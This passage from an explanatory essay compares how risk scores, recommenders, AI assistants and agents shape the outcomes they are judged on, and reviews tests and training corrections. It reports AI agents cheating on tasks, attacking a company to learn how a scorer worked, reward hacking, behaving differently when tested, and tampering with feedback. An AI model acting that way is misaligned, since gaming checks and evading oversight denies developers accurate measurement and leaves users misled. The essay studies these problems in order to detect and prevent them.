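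This is much like estimating Y(0) for someone in jail. METR wants to know whether the model could have solved each task honestly, but it can't observe that in an attempt where the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its honest success rate could be anything from 40 percent, if it would have failed every task it cheated on, to 70 percent, if it would have solved them all. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated gives 57 percent, or four of the remaining seven, which is correct only if the three excluded tasks were about as hard for the model as the rest.

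Excluding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is the selective labels problem from Section 1, except that the system being measured helped determine which labels were missing.

### Attempts to understand the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Because this happened in an evaluation, it does not prove that agents altered the labels used to train them.

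The scoring may have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026). If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, an agent that can't solve the task gets 0 for admitting it but averages 0.05 if it cheats with a 5 percent chance of success. By score alone, any chance of success makes cheating the better choice. But marks in an evaluation don't train the agent, so if the scoring explains its behaviour, the agent must already have been inclined to seek high marks, perhaps because of earlier training.

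METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a wider review of AI agents, found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case where an agent took extreme actions to gain long-term power. This fits the results for Hacker-Opus, which misbehaved for the sake of the task in front of it.

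Newer results suggest that the problem varies greatly between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* summarises the rates of reward hacking that the security company Gray Swan published across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of Anthropic's models were at 4.1 percent.

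Low rates of bad behaviour could mean that developers have removed many of the faults that taught models to cheat, or that models have become better at recognising tests. METR warned in June that it might become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Audits can miss serious problems. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of how severe the misbehaviour would be in cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

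### What a score can do and what an agent can do

The comparison with risk scores fails here because a score can only report a number. The PSA gives two scores from 1 to 6 and one yes-or-no flag, so it has at most 72 possible outputs. A researcher could list them all and study how judges respond to each. An agent that takes 20 steps, with ten options at each, has 100 billion billion possible sequences of actions. Its developers can't list the ones that affect the measurement, and even after fixing every known fault in the tests, they don't know how many others remain for the agent to find by trial and error.

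Defenders of the comparison can reply that a score works alongside courts, police and agencies, which can take many actions, including changing what is measured. Suppose a county's leaders want its pretrial programme to look successful. They could count a hearing as missed only if the defendant stays away for more than a week, and the recorded rate of missed hearings might fall from 20 to 12 percent without any change in defendants' behaviour. The police could replace some citations, which the PSA counts as new arrests, with informal warnings. An agency could stop counting arrests when the case ends, which would leave out the later arrests that detention causes.

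Some of these changes might be improvements, since someone whose bus was late has not fled. But they would all change the record without changing the conduct it is supposed to measure. An agent, like a whole court system, can therefore find new ways to influence its labels.

The two cases still differ in who finds the new ways and what happens next. In a court system, people change the rules, and fitting the next score to the altered records does not reward the score for the change. The people may be rewarded with funding or praise and may do it again, but a county is unlikely to rewrite its definition of a missed hearing more than a few times in a decade. An agent can try thousands of variations in a single training run, and the same process that scores them also changes the agent. A rule change also usually leaves a date and a written text, so a county that adopted the one-week rule could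 publish its rate under both definitions, much as METR published three time horizons for one model.

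## Which tests for outcome-shaping carry over to AI training

When a county publishes its missed hearings under two definitions, readers can see how much the count depends on the definition. To find out whether a system changed the outcome itself, researchers have to compare what happened under one output with what would have happened under another. Courts and platforms have several ways to do this, most of them easier to use on an AI system than on a defendant.

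### Predictions assigned at random

The most direct test is to assign predictions at random and see whether the outcomes differ. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes this test for yes-or-no outcomes. Half the cases get a prediction of 1 and half get a 0, regardless of their features. Once the outcomes are known, a chi-squared test checks whether the two groups' rates differ by more than chance would explain.

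The coin toss matters because people with high risk scores should have more new arrests than people with low ones even if the scores have no effect. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that, in general, the effect of a score can't be separated from the effect of the features used to calculate it using only records from a fixed formula, because people with the same features always get the same score.

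One exception is a score that moves in steps while the underlying risk rises smoothly, because people just above and just below a step are nearly alike but get different scores. This works poorly for the PSA, because two people whose scores differ by a point also differ in a real fact, such as a conviction. Any such method also requires a record of each prediction alongside its outcome.

For the randomised test, Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the number of cases needed in each group:

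N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions, and 3.841 is the threshold for the 0.05 level. At that level, the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. For the invented group from Section 2, with rates of 30 and 40 percent, the formula gives 3.841 × 0.91 / 0.02, or about 175 people per group. For rates of 30 and 32 percent, it gives about 4,108. The difference is a fifth as large but takes over 23 times as many people to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

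Even with that many people, the chance of detection is only about 50%, because the formula gives the group size at which a typical result just reaches the threshold, and about half of results fall short of it. An 80% chance requires groups about twice as large, or roughly 360 and 8,400 people each.

No court could ethically run this test as written, because a judge might jail Dana over a score of 6 that was set by a coin flip. Courts can instead randomise whether the judge sees the real score. In Dane County, staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

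In the preliminary data, which cover one year of follow-up, 28.0 percent of people (264 of 943) had a new arrest when the judge didn't see the PSA, compared with 27.3 percent (259 of 948) when the judge did. Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect. The trial is good evidence against a large effect, but it provides almost no evidence against a small one. By the formula above, groups of this size have an even chance of revealing a difference of about four percentage points, and the rough estimate in Section 2 put the real effect below half a point. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 62,000 people in each group.

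Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. In the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues randomised by defendant, so a person stayed in the same group at every later arrest. This matters if the first decision changes the record the person brings to the next hearing. The comparison can also become less clear if what judges learn from the scores they see affects their other decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the measured effect changes when researchers distribute the scores among judges differently.

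Random assignment is easy with raters. It doesn't put anyone at risk of jail, the raters have agreed to compare answers for pay, and each label arrives within minutes, so a small team might collect 350 ratings in a day. Assistants also supply some of the randomness, because they usually choose their words partly by chance and so answer the same request in different ways.

A better answer ought to get a better rating, so researchers have to randomise something that shouldn't matter, such as a confident tone, and keep the content fixed, as in the editing test proposed in Section 6. Hahm and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they gave GPT-4.1 pairs of similar answers with and without the word "AI".

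Experiments on users are almost as easy to run, but they again raise the question of consent. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a travel-planning site's AI assistant. The experiment measured subscriptions and clicks on affiliate links. The site did not explicitly tell users that they were part of an experiment, and the rules did not require formal ethics approval. The Dane County trial, by contrast, had approval from Harvard's review board.

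Companies sometimes randomise their recommendations for their own reasons. Gower-Winter and Krempl reuse records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended clothes at the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52 percent of the time. These tests measure whether position affects clicks, which is a much smaller change than a change in someone's taste in clothes.

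Outcome-shaping is easiest to test for in agents, because developers can usually restore a computer environment to its exact starting state. They can run the same task once with the test files editable and once with them locked, then compare the outcomes, which no court can do for Dana. If the recorded reward falls when the files are locked, the agent was probably earning some of it by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues ran a related experiment, described in Section 7, but they varied what the model believed about its grader, not what it could do to the grader.

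### Strict and lenient raters

The judge-leniency design uses chance assignment that already exists, and companies have something similar when they send answers to whichever rater is free. Suppose two raters each get 100 answers at random. The lenient rater approves 50, of which 14 are wrong, and the strict rater approves 40, of which 8 are wrong. The six extra errors must come from the ten extra approvals, so about 60 percent of the borderline approvals are mistakes.

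That is useful to know, but it isn't evidence of outcome-shaping, because approval doesn't change whether a program works. Approval changes the next version of the assistant, and both raters' choices go into that same version. To compare the effects of strict and lenient rating, the company would have to train a separate assistant on each, which would give it a sample of two.

A more promising test uses chance variation in what raters have seen. If some raters happened to get many answers from a new version on Monday and others got few, the company could compare how the two groups judge the same set of older answers on Friday. A difference would suggest that the new version had changed the raters' judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a related audit that would use timestamps and the share of recent prompts that were disturbing to check whether raters' preferences drift with exposure.

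Several assumptions from the courts need checking again in AI training. A company may not assign tasks to raters at random, since it might well send medical questions to doctors. Outsiders often can't check this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the datasets available to outsiders often lack detailed records of who got which task and don't reliably identify the raters.

The design also assumes that a strict rater never approves what a lenient one rejects. Someone who is strict about code but relaxed about tone violates this assumption. A court can do little to check the matching assumption about judges, because only one judge decides whether to release Dana at a given hearing. A company can show the same answer to both raters and count the exceptions, but a company with that much control could run the randomised test instead.

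Raters who work for the same contractor may also share habits, which makes their judgements less informative than the same number of independent ones. A standard correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between its members' judgements. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If a company assigned whole teams to one version of an answer, the 175 ratings per group would become nearly 3,700. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that no one has measured this correlation directly for RLHF raters. Randomising within each team avoids most of the cost, since the team's shared habits then affect both groups equally.

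### Users held out from the system

A platform can test for slow changes by keeping a random group of users away from its recommender for months. The odd-numbered cases in Dane County were a similar held-out group, but the only thing withheld was the risk score, which judges didn't see. Judges still detained some of those people, so the group doesn't show what happens if a court releases everyone.

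For a recommender, the held-out users might get a random feed or one ranked by an old, frozen model. At the end of the test, both groups should get the same feed, as Section 5 suggested, so that any difference in clicks comes from the users. If Maya's group still clicks on more chess videos than the held-out group, the recommender has changed its own labels.

The platform is in the best position to do this, but outsiders can do part of it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a guide to building browser extensions that capture a feed, rearrange it and add elements such as surveys. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the ten-day experiment on X discussed in Section 5, used such an extension. The extension intercepted each batch of posts, sent it to the researchers' server for scoring and reranking, and placed survey questions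 among the posts. The experiment measured attitudes and did not end with all participants seeing the same feed, so it can't show whether the reranking changed users' later clicks.

Tests of AI assistants need held-out users too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) screened 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or values, for example by endorsing the idea that others are persecuting them. Conversations with this potential became more common over time. The assistant may have caused some of that rise, or more people may have come to it with such beliefs. Comparison with a group that kept using an old version, or no assistant at all, could help separate these explanations.

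### How much power does a platform have over its users?

The tests so far ask whether one particular output changes outcomes. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a platform could change them if it tried:

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the data that user u produces now, z_f(u) is what the user would produce if the platform took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. If the data are minutes of chess videos, P is the largest average change in those minutes that the platform could cause.

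P is a maximum, so the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports such a bound for online search. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and made about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When adverts or shopping boxes also appeared above it, the fall was 66 percent.

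A click therefore depends partly on where the search engine put the link, so a model trained on raw clicks would underrate pages that an earlier version had placed lower. The experiment measured the search engine's influence on the next click, which could have happened without any change in the volunteers' tastes. The 80 volunteers also may not search as other people do.

We could define the same measure for a court, with defendants as the users and rearrest as the data. It would capture effects that comparisons of rates miss. Suppose detention causes a new arrest for 10 people in 100 (the backlash cases, in Imai and colleagues' terms) and prevents one for 10 others. The arrest rate doesn't change, so a randomised test would find no difference, even though the decision changed the outcome for 20 people. By the definition, the court's power is at least 20 percent. An experiment can't observe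 this directly, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that if P is small, a platform can gain little by steering its users and does nearly as well by fitting its current data. In their model, competition reduces P because users can leave, which a defendant can't do. The theorem is reassuring only if P is known to be small, and experiments can't show that because they give only lower bounds. Even if the action tested has a weak effect, another could have a strong one. P is nearly useless for agents, because an agent that can rewrite its own tests already has as much power over its reward as P can measure.

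### Comparing ratings with gold labels

Risk scores have no gold label for the outcome that matters, because nobody can check what Dana would have done if the judge had released her at once.

Assistants are easier to test, as long as the question has a checkable answer. Wen and colleagues compared raters' decisions with known solutions and found that false approvals rose after training. Developers can repeat this comparison throughout training and look for the point where raters' approval and correctness start to diverge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe simulations by Gao and colleagues that used a larger reward model as a substitute for the truth. The score that the assistant trained on kept rising after the larger model's score had started to fall.

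Both comparisons require an answer key or a substitute for one. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o gave some of its worst responses in conversations about people's doubts and anger, which have no answer key. Results from arithmetic and programming tasks might not carry over to those conversations.

The system must also be unable to influence the check. An agent should have no access to the hidden tests. Developers shouldn't use audit results to choose between versions, because that could favour versions that exploit mistakes in the audit, much as Section 4 described for other measures. A recommender usually has no gold label for taste. A platform can ask Maya whether she enjoys chess videos, but her answer may also reflect the month she spent watching them.

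### What a log of choices can't reveal

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that, for one kind of bias, more data on what users do can't solve this problem. In their model, a user repeatedly picks from several options, sees how well each choice turns out and learns from it. A biased user misperceives some of the results, and an observer sees only the choices.

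Suppose an option satisfies a user 40 percent of the time, but the user mistakes a quarter of the failures for successes. The option then seems to work 55 percent of the time (40 + a quarter of 60). This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 55 percent of the time, so no amount of log data can distinguish them. In simulations, every method that Biechy and colleagues tried did no better than guessing.

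Confirmation bias is different, because it depends on what the user already believes. A user who is confident in an option dismisses its failures and may stay with it forever, even if it is bad. An observer can expose the bias by making that option fail repeatedly, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated biased from unbiased users almost completely, compared with 27 rounds when users could choose freely. It is still unknown whether an observer could ever detect confirmation bias from logs alone.

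These results come from theory and simulation, with no human data. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. The test also fails for some fixed biases, such as when a user overlooks some successes but recognises every failure. Still, the proof limits what a platform can learn from Maya's clicks, which might mean that she enjoys chess videos or that she consistently overestimates how much she enjoys them.

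### Effects that tests can miss

An average can hide harm to a small group, such as the 2 percent of susceptible users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Suppose training raises the rate of harmful advice from 10 to 40 percent for these users and leaves it at 10 percent for everyone else. The overall rate rises to only 10.6 percent. By the formula above, a test needs nearly 20,000 users in each group to have an even chance of detecting that increase, but only 16 in each group if it is limited to susceptible users.

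Developers rarely know in advance who is susceptible. They could divide users into 50 types of equal size and test each one, with a stricter threshold because each test could give a false alarm. This would take about 45 users of each type per group, or 4,500 in all, compared with nearly 40,000 for the overall test. But it works only if one of the types matches the susceptible users. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that effects are uniform, and they warn that without this assumption their test can detect outcome-shaping but can't rule it out.

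Users also affect one another. If Maya sends chess videos to a friend in the held-out group, the friend's tastes may change too, and the experiment will understate the recommender's effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a measured effect of position is a lower bound on performative power only if users don't interfere with each other. A platform can reduce the problem by holding out whole towns or schools. But people in the same town resemble each other, so the experiment then needs many more people, for the same reason as with teams of raters.

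A capable system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The PSA can't do this, because the same nine facts always produce the same score. An AI model might hide bad behaviour, as METR warned, or behave worse, as Hacker-Opus did when researchers told it about a grader.

Developers can check for both by randomly including or leaving out signs of a test, such as an obviously artificial file name. If a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs with the signs and 20 percent without them, about 98 runs of each kind give an even chance of detecting the difference. This method checks only the signs that developers think of. An experiment hidden in ordinary use would have fewer signs, but the users might not know about it either.

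The table sets out how far each test works in the four cases.

| Test | Main assumption | Risk score | Assistant | Recommender | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Effects don't cancel out or fall on only a few people | Only by randomising whether the judge sees the score; misses small effects | Good for habits such as tone, with the content held fixed | Good for clicks, slow for tastes | Very good, because developers can rerun the same case |
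| Strict and lenient judges or raters | Chance assignment and consistent strictness | Good, but only for borderline defendants | Finds borderline mistakes, not the effect on the next version | No one in the judge's role | As for assistants, if people grade the work |
| Held-out users | The groups don't affect each other | Shows the effect of the score, not of releasing everyone | Good for lasting changes in users and raters | The best test for changed tastes | Rarely needed, because developers can reset the environment |
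| Performative power | The tested action is one the system could take | A lower bound at most | A lower bound at most | A lower bound, measured for search clicks | Nearly useless once the agent can reach its tests |
| Gold labels | The system can't influence the check | None for how a detained person would have behaved | Good where answers are checkable | Usually none for tastes | Good if the agent can't reach the check |
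| Forced failures | The user's bias depends on beliefs | Doesn't apply | Simulation only, and hard to justify with real people | Simulation only, and hard to justify with real people | Doesn't apply |

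## Which corrections carry over and which fail

Once a test shows that a system influences its own labels, developers can repair the data by estimating what the labels would have been without that influence, or change training so that the influence no longer raises the reward. The first method comes mostly from medicine and public services, and the second mostly from research on AI agents.

### Predicting the outcome under a named decision

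A score fitted to all of a court's records predicts outcomes under the mix of decisions its judges made. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) proposes predicting the outcome under a single decision, chosen in advance. A court would choose release, so its target would be E[Y(0) | x], the expected outcome if a defendant with features x were released.

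In an invented county with 100 defendants, half have another charge pending. The label covers arrests only until the case ends, so jail prevents some of them.

| | Released | New arrests among them | Detained | New arrests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pending charge | 40 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Pending charge | 10 | 6 | 40 | 12 |

The full records show 27 new arrests among 100 people. Dropping the detained defendants barely changes the rate, which becomes 28 percent (14 of 50). But if the released defendants are typical of their groups, releasing everyone would lead to new arrests for 20 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, or 40 of the 100 people.

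Weighting recovers this figure by letting each released person stand in for similar people whom the judges detained:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum, over released people, of Y / P(release | x)

Judges released 80 percent of the first group, so its 8 arrests count as 8 / 0.8 = 10. They released 20 percent of the second group, so its 6 arrests count as 6 / 0.2 = 30. The total is 40 arrests per 100 people.

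Coston and colleagues prefer a "doubly robust" version, which starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct its errors. Suppose the model predicts 20 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second, which gives an estimate of 35 arrests per 100 people. Among the ten released people with a pending charge, the model predicted 5 arrests and there were 6. The extra arrest has a weight of 5, which raises the estimate to 40. The method works if either the predictions or the estimated chances of release are right.

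Both versions need the features to include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour after release. If the judges released those ten people because relatives came to court to vouch for them, the other forty may be riskier, and no calculation from the table would reveal it. The methods also need comparable people who received the other decision. If judges had released only one of the 50 people with a pending charge, that person would have a weight of 50, and the weighted estimate would be 60 percent if the police rearrested that person and 10 percent if they didn't.

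Coston and colleagues tested the approach on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the outcomes both with and without treatment. The recorded rate of bad outcomes was 17 percent, but it would have been 40 percent if nobody had received treatment. An ordinary model looked better than one that predicted untreated risk when they compared predictions with the recorded outcomes, but it was worse when they used the true untreated outcomes.

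They also used over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict whether someone would report a family again within six months if the agency did not investigate. The ordinary model gave low scores to many families whom an investigation had helped. At the agency's existing rate of investigation, it would have left out nearly half of the cases in which the agency later placed the child outside the home. The model of uninvestigated risk would have selected 73 percent of those cases for investigation. This evidence is indirect, since placement depends on social workers' judgement, but it agrees with the simulation.

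Fairness checks can fail for the same reason. In another of their examples, a school tutors only boys, and everyone it tutors passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys than about girls.

Detention adds a further complication because it continues over time. Dana went home after three weeks, so she belongs neither with the people the judge released at once nor with those who stayed in jail. For treatments like this, Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, stop following people when they depart from a specified course of treatment and give more weight to similar people who remain. To estimate risk under immediate release, a court would exclude Dana's data from her first night in jail onward.

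Keogh and van Geloven applied this method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for liver transplants. The average predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list within three years was 54.1 percent without a transplant and 11.7 percent with one. In simulations designed to violate the method's assumptions, it still had a smaller error in 58 of 64 comparisons than a common shortcut, which checks predictions only on people who happened to follow the named course.

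### The other decision for a persuaded rater

The other decision is clear for a defendant, but for a rater it depends on what persuaded them. If a single answer's confident tone swayed the rater, the other decision is to show the same answer in a plain tone. Raters who saw plain answers can stand in for those who saw confident ones, provided the answers were otherwise alike.

Training can make this comparison impossible. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, every answer came to mention AI. If 99 percent of answers have a habit, each answer without it gets a weight of 100, and at 100 percent there are no answers without it to weight. A court that detained every member of a group would have the same problem, but reward-based training tends to create it whenever a habit increases the reward.

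Suppose a rater has used the assistant for a year and come to trust whatever it writes. Weighting could estimate how similar people judge answers after a year without the assistant, if enough of them exist, but people who avoid assistants may differ in other ways too. Even a perfect estimate would describe a group and would not restore this rater's earlier judgement. The company can use a gold label instead if the answer has one. For questions of taste, it also has to decide whether the earlier judgement deserves priority, as in Maya's case.

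An agent's developers rarely need weights, because they can rerun the task with the test files locked.

### Using past predictions as an input

Another correction is to record each prediction and give it to the next model as an extra feature. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* sets out when this can separate a prediction's effect from the effects of the person's other features.

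Suppose an arrest rate, in percent, is 2x + 0.5ŷ, where x is the number of past arrests and ŷ is the score. The county's formula for the score is ŷ = 4x, so someone with five past arrests scores 20 and has an arrest rate of 20 percent. The records fit both "rate = ŷ" and "rate = 4x" perfectly, but in the second equation the score has no effect.

The mistake appears only when the county changes the formula, say to ŷ = 2x. This person's score falls to 10 and the true rate falls to 15 percent, but the first equation predicts 10 percent and the second predicts 20 percent. In simulations based on census data, the fitted model made the first equation's mistake and attributed all of the features' effect to the prediction. It did worse under a new formula than a model that ignored past predictions.

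Adding a little randomness to the scores solves the problem. If the county had randomly raised or lowered each score by 2 points, people with five past arrests would have had rates of 21 and 19 percent, respectively. Dividing that gap of 2 percentage points by the 4-point difference in scores gives the correct effect of 0.5 percentage points per point of score.

The paper finds two other conditions that work without randomness. One is the stepped score described in Section 8. The other is a score that follows a more complicated formula than the true risk, so that any matching complication in the outcomes must come from the score. Both require the effects of the score and the features to add up in a simple way. The paper recommends changing a model gradually, because the further a new model departs from the old one, the more conclusions depend on such assumptions.

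If a score affects the outcome only through a yes-or-no decision, researchers can use chance variation in the decision instead of chance variation in the score. In courts, some of this variation comes from differences in judges' leniency. The partly random wording of an AI assistant's answers provides more, and developers can record every answer along with its probability.

The method assumes that predictions do not change the features. A recommender's features include the user's viewing history, which its earlier recommendations helped to create. Recorded recommendations can therefore show how placing a chess video first affects Maya's next click, but not how a month of chess videos changed her. Similarly, if everyone with the same history has had the same exposure, the records cannot show how a persuaded rater would have judged an answer without that exposure.

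### Naive updating and the people left unscored

Developers often skip these repairs and refit a model to recent records. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this naive updating in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Suppose a hospital's score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors stop prescribing it to patients with high scores. The next version learns from the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions. The drug now looks safer than it is, and doctors who follow the new version may leave patients on it.

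A better model can make this worse, because the more accurately a score identifies people whom doctors can help, the more their outcomes depart from its predictions, and the more the next version may underestimate their risk. Liley and colleagues also show that a better fitting method can appear to perform worse in use, which could lead a hospital to reject a good update. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object to monitoring schemes that treat a fall in accuracy as a fault to fix by updating, because accuracy can fall when treatment succeeds.

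Naive updating can also preserve mistakes. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a model's errors affect the labels used to update it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a model wrongly flags 90 of the others. If clinicians accept a third of these false alarms and record the diagnosis, the next version learns from 130 recorded cases, 30 of them false.

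Refusing to update a risk score isn't safe either. If a county starts sending defendants reminders about their hearings, a score based on records from before the reminders will overestimate how many hearings they miss. Raji and colleagues call forecasts that carry old risks forward in this way "zombie predictions."

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving a random group of people unscored and fitting the next version of the model to their outcomes. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Patients in the holdout group would get the usual care without a score, so some who needed aspirin might not get it.

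A larger group gives a better next version but leaves more people without the score's benefit. With n people held out of N, the total cost is

cost(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for an unscored person, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person scored by a model fitted to n people. Suppose 10 percent of unscored patients have complications and the rate for scored patients is 5 percent plus 5/n. For 10,000 patients, the best holdout group has 1,000 people:

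| People held out | Expected complications |
|---|---|
| 200 | 755 |
| 1,000 | 595 |
| 5,000 | 755 |
| Everyone | 1,000 |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding no one out can be unethical because everyone then gets a worse score. Under their assumptions, the excess cost of a well-chosen holdout scheme grows with population size to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has about four times the cost. With naive updating or no updating, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population. The scheme requires that risks change slowly between updates and that doctors don't learn the score's patterns and apply them to unscored patients.

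People who got a score but no treatment can't replace a random holdout group, because doctors had reasons not to treat them. In a court, judges would still detain some people in the unscored holdout group, so the court would need to combine the holdout with weighting to estimate the outcome under release. The weighting is easier if judges without scores release a wider range of defendants.

For an assistant, the holdout group would be raters who had never used it. Comparing their ratings with those of other raters could reveal a lasting change in the others, but each answer could still persuade the holdout raters as they read it. For a recommender, held-out users provide labels that it hasn't influenced, but a model trained on those labels would choose Maya's recommendations based on the tastes of people who never had her month of chess. An agent has no equivalent, because a task it never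 attempts produces no reward to learn from.

### Judging an action the agent didn't take

Some AI researchers leave the influence in place and try to stop training from rewarding it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider agents that can tamper with any feedback they receive. Their agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other.

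Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any approval given at that moment. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. With decoupled approval, the action it carries out has no connection to the one under review. If it tampers with probability p, the average approval is

for working: 1 + 10p

for tampering: 0 + 10p

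The boost is the same on both lines, so working always leads by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupling gives the right incentives for a broad class of such distortions. In simulated 3D worlds, ordinary agents learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval did the intended task.

The method can fail when tampering favours particular actions. Suppose tampering changes the feedback program to give tampering 10 and working 0. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average approval is 1 − p for working and 10p for tampering, so training favours tampering once p exceeds 1/11. The method also has a practical drawback, because someone has to judge a proposed action without seeing its results.

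If an assistant's earlier answers have made a rater more generous towards every answer, decoupling cancels the change. It can't cancel the effect of a persuasive answer on the rater judging it, because the rater has to read that answer. Decoupling also fails when a recommender has raised a user's approval of some actions more than others. For example, a month of chess videos raises Maya's approval of chess in particular.

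### Taking away the credit for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the causal diagrams from Section 4. Developers mark part of the world as "delicate", such as a user's opinions, and train the system only on effects that don't pass through it. For a recommender with a baseline item a₀, the objective could be

E[clicks if it shows item a, but opinions develop as they would after a₀]

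Suppose a chess video would get two clicks from Maya because of her present tastes and four more by giving her a new interest. A cooking video would get three clicks without changing her tastes. The chess video scores higher on total clicks, 6 to 3, but the path-specific objective excludes the four clicks that come from the new interest, so the cooking video scores higher on it, 3 to 2.

This removes the incentive to change her tastes, but the system could still change them by accident. The larger problem is that nobody can observe Maya watching chess while her opinions develop as if she had watched something else, so developers have to build a causal model of her and choose the baseline. For an assistant, they would also have to separate persuasion from information, even though a good explanation also changes a rater's opinion.

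Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) avoids the need for such a model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. Rewards from later steps don't flow back to it:

ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + the overseer's approval of step 1

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded for passing them. It passes 60 percent of thorough tests on average and all trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with the second step's reward, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer might give thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.3, so the agent learns to write thorough tests even if the overseer has never thought of this way to cheat.

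Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA on language models that wrote tests and code, language models that summarised loan applications before deciding on them, and a grid-world agent that could interfere with a sensor. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, without giving the overseer any extra information.

MONA can't discover a good long plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. An assistant trained this way wouldn't be rewarded for making a user easier to please next week, but it would still be rewarded for an answer that misleads the overseer today. The overseer must also be independent of the system's influence, because a user whose tastes the system has already changed may approve of changing them further.

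### Waiting for the consequences

Raters often approve advice before they know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI assistants exploit this by making raters too optimistic. For example, if a shop's AI assistant wrongly tells a customer that a blender is dishwasher-safe, the customer might rate the answer highly at first, but would rate it poorly after the dishwasher damaged the blender.

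Real consequences can take weeks to appear, so Liang and colleagues show raters simulated ones before asking for a judgement. They tested this with assistants that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on these judgements served users better than training on immediate ones, both in the simulations and in evaluations with people. In their theoretical analysis, the method helps even when the assistant's own model simulates the consequences, although raters could still miss the result that matters if the simulation is poor.

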